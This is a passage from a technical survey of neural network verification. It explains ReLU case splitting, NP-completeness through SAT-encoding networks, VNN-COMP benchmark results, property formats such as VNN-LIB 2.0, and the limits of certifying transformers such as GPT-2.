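A wider input domain also makes the problem harder because more neurons become unstable. When x ranges from 0.6 to 1, both neurons in the example are always on, and the network is just the line 1 − x. When x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the second neuron is unstable, and when x ranges from −1 to 1, both are. Local robustness is relatively easy to prove because many neurons stay stable within a small neighbourhood around one image. A property that covers all possible images doesn't have this advantage.

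Splitting partly reverses the effect, since each split narrows the ranges of other neurons. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that checks during the search which neurons this has made stable, so that it never has to split them.

### A network that encodes a logic problem

Probably no method can always avoid the explosion of cases. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, in this case a counterexample, is quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

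The classic problem of this kind is 3-SAT. Given a logical formula made of three-term clauses, such as "a or b or not c", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. One can show that network verification is at least as hard by turning any such formula into a network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built networks this way for SAT ReLU, one of the problem sets at VNN-COMP.

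One way to build such a network is to represent true as an input of 1 and false as an input of 0. The clause "a or b or not c" is represented by the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). This neuron outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 if every clause is true and is lower otherwise.

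The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network must include a check that rules out fractions. The function f from the worked example does this, because it is 0 at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of f over all the variables, so y₂ ≤ 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. With v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs, the same layout as in SAT ReLU. Proving that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 proves that the formula has no solution.

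Triangles alone can never rule out a solution on this network, so the verifier has to split. If every input is 0.5, each clause neuron receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so y₁ = 1. The real f(0.5) is 0.5, which would make y₂ positive, but the triangle for ReLU(x − 0.5) allows an output of 0.25 where the real neuron gives 0, and this brings f down to 0.5 − 2·0.25 = 0. The relaxed problem therefore has this fake solution for every formula.

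SAT ReLU contains 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, each with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 instances, with a time limit of under two minutes per instance. Two others found counterexamples for all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50. A good guess can be enough to find a solution, but a proof has to rule out every possibility. These results don't conflict with the theory, since a formula with 100 variables is small by the standards of dedicated SAT solvers.

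NP-completeness also affects how long proofs are. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every formula that has no solution, and most researchers doubt that it is possible. Some true properties of networks may therefore have only extremely long proofs, which would take a long time to check as well as to find. Code has the same problem, because a few lines of Python can evaluate such a formula, and proving that they never return "true" is just as hard.

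### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

The triangle is already the smallest convex shape (one without dents) that contains a ReLU's graph over a given range, so it can't be improved for a single neuron. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested how much this restricts verifiers. Fast tools only approximate the best limit that the triangles allow, so the researchers solved the relaxed problem exactly for a range of image classifiers. The exact answers were not much better than the fast ones, and a large gap remained between what the relaxation could prove and what attacks on the networks suggested was true. The researchers described this as a barrier for all methods that relax each neuron separately.

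The worked example has the same barrier at 0.75. Getting below it without splitting requires an inequality that involves both neurons, for example

h₁ ≤ (x + 1 + 2h₂)/3

The inequality holds for every x from −1 to 1. When x is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. From 0 to 0.5 it reduces to x ≤ (x + 1)/3, which is true whenever x is at most 0.5, and from 0.5 to 1 the two sides are equal. Substituting the inequality into the output gives f ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (4/3)h₂. Since h₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, this bound is never more than 0.5, which proves the property without any splitting.

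An inequality like this is a multi-neuron constraint. It is also a cutting plane, an inequality that all real behaviour satisfies but some of the fake behaviour allowed by the relaxation does not. Here it removes the fake point x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.75, h₂ = 0, which kept the limit at 0.75. MN-BaB, one of the verifiers that König compared, combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, some of which it derives from its own search. If one branch shows that no counterexample has a certain neuron on and another off, α,β-CROWN can rule out that combination in the rest of the tree.

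Choosing which neurons to combine is difficult because a network with 1,000 unstable neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A complete description of how all the neurons depend on each other would immediately show whether the property holds, but working it out is as hard as the original problem. Multi-neuron constraints therefore overcome the barrier that Salman and colleagues described, but verification remains NP-complete.

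Troxell and colleagues built networks that are especially hard for methods that consider one neuron at a time. The neurons come in pairs, and either neuron in a pair can be off, but not both at once. If a verifier relaxes the two separately, its bounds allow both to be off. The property was true by construction in all 14 test problems. With ten minutes for each problem on an ordinary server without a GPU, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

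### Harder and easier networks of any size

These examples suggest that the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Relusplitter, a tool described in Li and Nguyen's *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, shows this by rewriting a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. The rewrite makes stable neurons unstable but leaves the outputs the same, so every true property remains true.

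A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Suppose the value z entering some ReLU always lies between 1 and 3 on the domain, so the neuron is stable and the verifier can treat it exactly. Now replace z by

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

and pass the result to the original ReLU. The expression equals z for every input, so the network computes the same function as before. But z − 2 lies between −1 and 1, which makes both new neurons unstable. When z is 2, the triangles now allow any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The verifier has to split to recover something it previously knew exactly.

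The Relusplitter problems at VNN-COMP 2026 mixed original networks, including some from ACAS Xu, with rewritten versions. The two best tools solved all 120, proving 96 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 24. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, found the same 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 properties. The rewriting adds some neurons, which make verification difficult mainly because they are unstable.

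The opposite is also possible. Troxell and colleagues describe networks that can be as large as anyone likes and remain easy to verify. The first layers apply a function such as

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

to each input. This equals the constant t whenever x lies between a and b. If the whole input domain lies between those limits, everything after the first layers receives the same numbers every time, and the rest of the network could have billions of weights without adding a single case. Four of the five verifiers tested proved all five problems of this type, in less than six seconds on average. (The fifth could not read the networks.)

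This example shows that having a trillion parameters wouldn't by itself make a property impossible to prove. The difficulty depends more on how much the network's internal behaviour varies over the input domain. The example doesn't show that large language models would be easy to verify, because no useful network ignores its input like this.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

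NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no verifier can quickly settle every property of every network, but we can't infer from this how often training produces a hard network or at what size verification becomes difficult. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers on industrial problems far too large to check case by case, because those problems have structure that a solver can exploit. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* reports that the logical clauses in network verification share important characteristics with those industrial problems.

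ACAS Xu is an encouraging example. In 2017 its properties took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes each, although the theorem hadn't changed and the networks still have 2^300 conceivable combinations. Both methods and hardware had improved in between.

The theorem also allows a sound verifier to always be fast, as long as it may answer "inconclusive". Interval bounds already work this way. But an inconclusive answer, like a timeout, leaves a developer without the proof they need before deployment.

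How hard a problem is depends partly on the verifier. König ran five CPU-based tools with their default settings on 2,500 robustness problems for MNIST networks. Of these problems, 1,913 were solved by at least one tool, but only 42 were solved by all five. So when one method times out, another might still succeed on the same network.

How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained networks so that each neuron tends to stay on or stay off across similar inputs. This left fewer unstable neurons and tighter bounds, and the networks could be verified for larger input changes than networks trained by other methods.

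But even networks trained with verification in mind can be hard to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness properties each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it ran out of time on about 5% of the properties. Two of the networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel of small colour photographs. The wider one had 1,433 timeouts, against 658 for the other. For two more networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the extra width made almost no difference, with 132 timeouts against 134.

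The properties for the last two networks covered much larger input domains but caused far fewer timeouts, probably because training had to keep these networks' behaviour steady over a larger neighbourhood. However, they classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 84% for the other two. Much of that loss comes from requiring robustness to larger changes, and would occur even without verification. Still, developers who make a network steadier in order to verify it may have to give up some of its ability, and losing ability is also the main worry about replacing a network with code.

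## Which properties and which inputs can verifiers deal with?

Verifiers accept only properties whose input and output conditions can be written as inequalities between numbers. At VNN-COMP, researchers write the conditions that a counterexample would satisfy. For example, to check that the two-neuron network f from the worked example never outputs more than 0.6 when x is between −1 and 1, they could write −1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and f(x) > 0.6. A verifier would then prove the property by showing that no x satisfies all three.

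People have used this format for requirements ranging from the label a network gives one photograph to the safety of a controller in every state it might reach. But the broadest proofs are about networks with only a few inputs.

### Small changes around one image

Local robustness usually allows every pixel to vary a little. MetaRoom, a set of problems about indoor robots, instead uses the changes caused by camera movement. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues used detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms to calculate how an image changes as the camera shifts, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier has to prove that the network, which chooses among 20 labels, gives the same label to every image within those limits.

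The movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples in which the camera may move 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turn 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. If each proof covers 10⁻⁵ metres in both directions, one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs, all for a camera that faces the same way. Three tools each proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six others.

The property lets all 5,376 numbers in each image vary independently, although a real camera movement changes them together. A proof therefore covers more images than the camera could take, which does no harm, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera movement would produce.

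The output condition can be more flexible than "the label stays the same". One set of problems uses a much smaller version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture. Each property requires only that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties.

### Output ranges and monotonicity

Some networks output a number instead of a label, and their users may need a limit on the error. In a learned database index, for example, a network predicts where a record is stored from the record's key, and the database searches near that position. If the error has a proven limit, the database can restrict its search to that range. The property to verify is a set of interval pairs, where the network must map every key in the first interval of a pair to a position in the second.

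The same problem set, NN4Sys, includes networks that estimate how many records match a query and networks that choose the quality of streamed video. Some of their properties require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the set, but the researchers had to simplify some of the networks first. The original learned index consists of several networks, and the first one's prediction determines which runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle that choice, so the researchers trained a single larger network to replace all of them.

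Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Their inputs are 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over time. Some properties limit how far the estimate may move when between two and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others test monotonicity near a recorded example, with shifts of 5% to 20%. A further group requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges, regardless of any recorded example. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, of which 45 were true and 17 false.

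### Safety from every state

A property can also cover every state a controlled system might be in. A controller reads the state, such as a position and a speed, and chooses an action. One way to prove that the system stays safe indefinitely is to find a region of safe states that the system never leaves under the controller's actions.

For example, suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is approaching a wall at distance d and speed v. In the region d ≥ 0, the car hasn't gone through the wall, but a car one metre away at 20 m/s will leave the region even if it brakes. The region d ≥ v²/10 works better because v²/10 is the stopping distance, so a car that starts to brake in this region stays in it until it stops. Each condition concerns only a single state or step, but together they imply that the car never hits the wall.

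cersyve, a problem set by Yujie Yang and colleagues, uses networks to define such regions. It contains nine common control tasks, whose states consist of two to six numbers. The researchers combine the region, the controller and a model of how the system moves into one network, so that ordinary verifiers can handle it. The verifier must then prove both conditions for every state within fixed bounds. Three tools settled all 12 instances at VNN-COMP 2026, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

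A counterexample is useful here because it identifies a state where the region needs correcting. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), Yang and colleagues made verification part of training and obtained verified regions for all nine tasks. The proof covers only the modelled system, and they warn that a real application would have to allow for errors in the model of how the system moves.

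### Stability of a controller

A safe drone might still circle forever without reaching its target. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a controller makes a drone settle, using a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling. The drone moves in a vertical plane, so its state has six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. Researchers trained the controller and V, and used another small network to approximate the drone's motion.

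Each property covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are constants, so the shape of the input domain depends on V and isn't just a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number in x. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a verifier that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built with an AI coding assistant, settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of the properties. The network's size cannot be what stopped them, since Ladner and colleagues list it at only 275 parameters, but some tools may lack good support for such properties.

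### Behaviour over a period of time

If nobody has a suitable region or Lyapunov function, a verifier can follow the system step by step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools that do this. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 problems in which a network controls a system described by differential equations.

In the cruise-control problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must not fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, that minimum is 52 metres.

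The tools must compute which accelerations the network could choose from anywhere in the starting range, and which states the cars could then reach a tenth of a second later. They repeat this 50 times to cover five seconds, and any looseness in the bounds compounds from step to step, as it does from layer to layer in a network. Three of the four tools therefore use polynomials to track how the quantities depend on each other, much as linear relaxation does inside a network. The fourth, immrax, treats the controller as reacting continuously instead of every tenth of a second, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system.

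The proofs cover only a limited time and a limited set of starting states. In another problem, a simple car must reach a target area within ten seconds, and its starting position may vary by only 0.05 in each direction. Verifying a cersyve region is harder to set up, because somebody has to find the region first, but the guarantee has no time limit. Sasaki and colleagues note that most verification work still considers networks in isolation, and they call reasoning about networks within physical systems a key challenge.

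### Broad proofs need few inputs

The more numbers a network takes as input, the smaller the share of possible inputs that one proof usually covers.

| Problem set | Numbers in the input | What one property covers |
|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | Every input from −2 to 2 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed bounds |
| Collins component life | 400 to 800 | Changes to a few readings, or certain ranges of readings |
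| MetaRoom | 5,376 | One image and a tiny camera movement |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | One photograph with small changes to some or all of its pixels |

The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. In TLLVerifyBench, several tools settled all 32 properties over the whole input domain, even though the networks have up to 67 million parameters. These networks have a special structure, and many of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property concerns a single photograph.

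Part of the reason is that the number of boxes needed to cover the whole domain grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as with ACAS Xu and MNIST. A verifier can sometimes use larger boxes where the network's behaviour is simple, but there is no evidence that image classifiers are simple enough to offset this growth.

A faster verifier would not fully solve the problem, because someone also has to describe the domain. For a car, limits on distance and speed define a meaningful set of situations, but limits on pixel values don't define the set of all photographs of stop signs, because almost every image that satisfies them is random noise. Researchers use tiny neighbourhoods partly because they can be confident that the right label stays the same there.

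One way to avoid both difficulties is to attach a second network that generates the images. Researchers did this with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The second network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 of its properties. But the proofs cover the generated images, so they support conclusions about the real aircraft only to the extent that those images resemble the ones from its camera.

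### Sentences become boxes of numbers

Text is harder because there is no obvious way to change a sentence "a little". safeNLP, by Marco Casadio and colleagues, shows how researchers turn the problem into one that verifiers can handle. Its 1,080 instances come from two collections of sentences, one about whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot and the other about medical questions.

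For a sentence such as "Are you a robot?", the researchers generate variants with typing errors and changed words, and have a language model called Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an embedding, which in this problem set is a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then take the smallest box that contains all the variants' embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies every point in the box as positive, meaning that the user is asking about a robot.

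Two tools settled every instance, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. So about 61% were false, even though the researchers had trained the networks to be robust on such boxes.

The proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which computes each sentence's embedding. A new phrasing of the question, such as "Is there a person there?", may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Enlarging the box to include more phrasings makes the property harder to prove.

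The box can also contain points that may be far from any variant. If two variants had the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0). A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. A sentence with a different meaning might have an embedding inside the box near one of them, and the proof would then guarantee that the classifier gets that sentence wrong. Many other points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample doesn't necessarily reveal a question that would fool the system.

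In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between boxes and meanings the embedding gap. They recommend that researchers report both how many boxes they verified and how badly those boxes fit the sentences' meanings. In their experiments, building boxes from meaning-preserving variants of sentences reduced the gap but did not remove it.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only be a filter. It could detect that a user is asking about a robot, and ordinary code could then give a fixed, honest answer. If the system passed the question to a chatbot instead, the proof would not cover the reply.

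### What the property format can express

Before 2020, each verifier had its own format for networks and properties, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). VNN-COMP then adopted a common format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one block of inputs and one of outputs, which made some simple requirements awkward to state.

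Some properties, such as monotonicity, compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. To verify them, researchers had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file isn't the one people deploy, and that the verifier can't reuse its analysis of one copy to save work on the other.

Other researchers built part of the property into the network. The taxiing controller's output had to stay within a range that depended on its input, so they added connections that copied the inputs to the output. Checking physical constraints in a set of power grid problems required sines and cosines, so they put those calculations into the network too.

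Version 2.0 allows a property to mention several networks, or several copies of the same one. To check monotonicity, a user can declare a network f and a copy of it, give them inputs x and x′ with x ≤ x′, and ask for a case where f(x) > f(x′). A property can also refer to several blocks of inputs and outputs, such as an image together with a list of measurements, or to values inside the network.

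The new version also supports nonlinear constraints, in which variables can be multiplied together. The car's stopping region needs this because 10d ≥ v² squares the speed. Sources differ on how much has changed. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0, but also mention nonlinear arithmetic as a new feature that tools need not support. They may disagree because version 1.0 never had a formal syntax, and different tools accepted different things.

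Four problem sets at VNN-COMP 2026, with 50 instances each, were available only in the new format. α,β-CROWN earned full points on all 200 instances. It proved 34 cruise-control properties with nonlinear constraints and 46 properties that relate pairs of ACAS Xu networks. In the other two sets, on monotonicity and on a network with several kinds of input, it found counterexamples to all 100 properties. The tools can evidently read the new kinds of property, but these results give little indication of how hard such properties are to prove.

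Version 2.0 supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication as arithmetic operations, so sines and cosines must remain inside the network. Each block of inputs or outputs must have a fixed size. A property also can't combine "every" with "some", as in "in every state, some action avoids a crash", because the verifier only searches for one set of inputs that satisfies all the inequalities. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited range of expressible properties as a current challenge, along with scale.

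### What the format leaves out for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the chosen token becomes part of the next input. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express a property of one such step, for example that a certain token keeps the highest score when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly.

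Longer outputs quickly become impractical to describe. A user could declare one copy of the model for each token and link each output to the next input, but a 500-token answer would need 500 linked copies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying which token scores highest in every possible case takes about 10 billion comparisons per step. No single property of this kind can cover answers of unlimited length. The format also has no way to express probabilities, although chatbots often choose among likely tokens at random.

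For controllers, cersyve avoids having to check an unlimited number of steps by proving two conditions about a single step. Doing the same for a chatbot would require using inequalities to define a region of safe conversations that no reply could take a conversation out of. No problem set at VNN-COMP includes anything like this.

Tool use adds another difficulty, because when a model searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of its next input. The cruise-control problem has equations for how the car responds to the network's decisions, but there are no such equations for what a web search returns. A cautious user could allow the result to be any text, but then the property would have to hold for every possible web page. Verifiers can't handle such broad domains when there are many inputs.

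VNN-LIB also can't refer directly to a model's effects in the world, such as whether an email defrauds the person who reads it, because its conditions are about numbers in a network. A second network could score the email for fraud, and the property could require a low score. A set of image problems called cGAN already does something similar. One network draws a road with a car at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the request. A proof guarantees only that the estimate is close, so the picture could still show the car at the wrong distance if the second network misjudges it.

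Some of these limits are reasons to prefer code. Specifications in Dafny or Lean can cover lists of any length and combine "every" with "some", so they can state requirements that VNN-LIB can't. But they don't make fraud easier to define, and verifying that a program never writes fraudulent emails would require that definition just as much as verifying a network would.

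## Can verifiers handle transformers and language models?

Today's language models are transformers, and verifiers work much less well on transformers than on the networks described so far. Researchers can prove properties of small transformers, usually for very small changes to the input. The most ambitious results of 2026 concern a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and they rely partly on sampling.

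### Attention multiplies one uncertain number by another

A transformer represents each token of a text, or each patch of an image, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. Each layer computes three more lists from each embedding: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token B is to token A, the layer multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token A then receives the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

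In a ReLU network, the verifier multiplies uncertain numbers only by constants. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and both are uncertain because both depend on the input. Suppose each has 64 numbers, as in GPT-2, all between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval bounds put each product between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. The layer adds the 64 products and divides by 8 (the square root of 64), so the score lies between 6.48 and 9.68.

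Softmax uses exponentials, which magnify differences between scores. With two tokens, the first one's weight is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. If the verifier's bounds place both scores between 6.48 and 9.68, the scores could differ by up to 3.2 in either direction. After a single softmax step, the first token's weight could then be anything from 4% to 96%, so either token could matter far more than the other.

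A verifier can avoid some of this looseness by tracking that both scores use the same query and bounding their difference directly. The two keys differ by at most 0.2 in each number, and the query's numbers are at most 1.1, so the scores differ by at most 64 × 0.22 / 8 = 1.76. The weight then lies between 15% and 85%.

The layer next multiplies the weights by the values, which is another product of uncertain numbers. Suppose the two values are 10 and 12. Their weighted average must lie between 10 and 12, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range of 3.3 to 18.7, because it allows both weights to be 15%, or both 85%. Transformer verifiers therefore need to use the fact that the weights add up to 1. The average is highest when each token's score is at one end of its range, high for tokens with large values and low for the others, so finding the exact maximum takes fairly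 little computation. *Vertex-Softmax: Tight Transformer Verification via Exact Softmax Optimization* (2026) uses exact optimisation to tighten the bounds at this step.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the list's standard deviation, which is also uncertain. For a list of two different numbers, the result is always −1 and 1, in the same order as the inputs. The list (3, 3.1) becomes (−1, 1), but raising the first number by 0.2 changes both outputs by 2, giving (1, −1). The effect is less extreme for longer lists, but dividing by a small and uncertain number can still make the bounds much wider.

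Verification also takes more work for longer texts. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long has four times as many scores to bound.

### Tighter bounds on a product

Linear relaxation, which encloses a ReLU in a triangle, can also enclose a product between planes. If a query number q and a key number k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. Both upper limits are linear, and the tighter one is whichever of q and k is smaller. For example, when q = 0.2 and k = 0.8, the product is 0.16, and the limit of 0.2 from q is tighter than the limit of 0.8 from k.

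The same idea works for any range. If q is at least q_L and k is at most k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

The opposite ends of the two ranges give a second upper limit. Using whichever limit is lower at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would no longer be linear. Choosing between the limits separately for every product would also multiply the number of cases, much as unstable neurons do.

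Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to reuse the existing methods for ReLU. The lower of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k). Replacing this ReLU with the line α(q − k), for any α from 0 to 1, gives the upper limit

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

This is the first plane when α = 0, the second when α = 1, and a blend of the two for values in between. A verifier can adjust α for each product, as α,β-CROWN does for each unstable neuron. The standard method, which Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published in 2020, always uses the same plane.

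Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their method with the standard one on ten models that classify a text's sentiment, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT. They set 140 problems for each model, each requiring the classification to stay the same when the embeddings of certain words move by up to a set distance. The new method gave more precise results on most of the 1,400 problems but took longer. It handles only transformers that classify a whole text, so these proofs don't cover text generation.

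Other researchers use zonotopes, which record where the uncertainty in each number comes from. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies them to fairness certificates for language models. It defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown factor between −1 and 1. Suppose a query number is 1 + 0.1β and a key number is 1 − 0.1β, where β is the same unknown factor in both. Their product is 1 − 0.01β², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval bounds would give 0.81 to 1.21 because they ignore the shared β.

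An ordinary zonotope can't store the β² term, so the verifier covers it with a small additional range. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this method to verify language models with CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. The bounds stay sound but loosen with depth, because each nonlinear step adds more of these ranges. The paper notes that verifiers for large networks usually have loose bounds like these and are incomplete.

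### Vision transformers at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, which classify images. The α,β-CROWN team designed the set and kept its two networks small because transformers are hard to verify. One network has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads (separate sets of queries, keys and values) in each layer. The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. VGGNet16, the largest image classifier in the competition, has about 1,800 times as many.

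The designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by constants that are fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as another weighted sum. The set therefore tests attention and softmax but not layer normalisation, one of the difficulties of ordinary transformers.

Each property requires the network's label for a small photograph to stay the same even if every colour value changes by up to 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove or disprove each property. The networks correctly label only about 60% of unaltered test photographs, even though there are ten possible labels.

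The problems are harder than a random sample would be. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers removed properties that a basic bound propagation method could easily prove and those for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A verifier's success rate on this set would therefore understate the share of properties of these two networks that it could settle.

Attention is less of an obstacle when the input domain has few dimensions. The competition's overview also lists vision transformers in the aircraft taxiing set, where each property involves only four inputs. Nine tools settled every property in the set.

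### What counts as a small change to a text?

Words don't vary continuously (there is no word at every point between "good" and "great"), so researchers usually vary the embeddings instead. A typical property is that the answer stays the same if every number in every token's embedding changes by at most some small amount ε.

However, the points near an embedding may not correspond to any other text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses values of ε up to 0.002 and calculates that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The input domain then contains exactly one real text. The proof may still show that the network is stable at that point, but it doesn't cover even one typing error or the replacement of one word with a synonym.

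Covering real changes requires a much larger domain. If each of ten words has five possible replacements, there are 6^10 versions of the sentence, or about 60 million. The interval methods described in *NLP Verification* can cover all of them by drawing a box around each word's alternatives. But these boxes have the same embedding gap as safeNLP's, and their size makes the bounds loose.

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on BERT-tiny, a small language model with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. They took three sets of five paraphrases and covered all the mixtures of the embeddings in each set, a region up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one. For each attention head in the first layer, they checked whether it would always give the most weight to the same token, whether chosen tokens would always receive at least 20% of its weight, and how much the evenness of its weights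 could vary. The method certified the first property in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other. It certified the second property in 71% of cases for the first head and in 14% to 71% for the other. The limits on evenness were also narrower for the first head. They did not verify the model's final answer over these regions.

### GPT-2 and the safety factor

For GPT-2, which has 12 layers and chooses among 50,257 tokens, Zhang and colleagues consider whether the most likely next token stays the same. They tested 50 texts at each value of ε, and each text took about 22 seconds. In the table, "survived attacks" means that neither random sampling nor a deliberate search found a change that altered the predicted token.

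| Largest change to each embedding number | Certified | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

When the researchers passed the bounds through GPT-2 one layer at a time, they could not certify any attention patterns in the second layer. They then approximated all the earlier layers at once with a linear function, using the slopes at the original text, and allowed for the error in this approximation. With this change, they certified 48% of the patterns, on texts of eight tokens.

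Whether the result is a proof depends on how they limit that error. A tight limit would be very hard to calculate for a whole transformer, so they estimate one by sampling 30 nearby inputs and recording how much the slopes change. For the final prediction, they also compare the 20 most likely tokens directly and rule out the other 50,000 or so by estimating how far the network's last internal values can move. To get that estimate, they take the largest movement among 20 sampled inputs and multiply it by a safety factor of 2.

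The factor of 2 comes from trial and error. Earlier drafts used 1.5, which led the method to certify two cases in which an attack changed the predicted token. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but reduced the share certified at the largest ε from 54% to 40%. Attacks have since found no false certificate among 450 combinations of text and ε, 150 for GPT-2 and 300 for BERT-tiny.

That is good evidence, but it comes from testing. No fixed safety factor can make up for samples that miss the important inputs. The two-neuron function f from the worked example is 0 for every x up to 0 and reaches 0.5 at a larger x. If every sampled x is below 0, the largest sampled output is 0, and doubling it still gives 0.

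Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their certified results sound. They argue that a limit can always be calculated without sampling, and that on a small four-layer transformer this limit was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one, and in one case about 2,000 times larger. But they didn't use the calculated limit to certify GPT-2's predictions. The gap between the two limits mostly shows how much weaker the results would be if every step were proved, and it can't show that the sampled limit is large enough.

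The method appears to have issued at least two false certificates for the same four-layer transformer. At one setting, it certified that 34 of the 40 attention patterns in the last layer would not change, but only 32 stayed unchanged under the attacks.

So the method is not a sound verifier of GPT-2's output by the definition used here. SobolBox, a tool at VNN-COMP, also relies on sampled extremes when it reports a property as proved. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes those results as high-confidence but unsound, a description that fits the GPT-2 results too.

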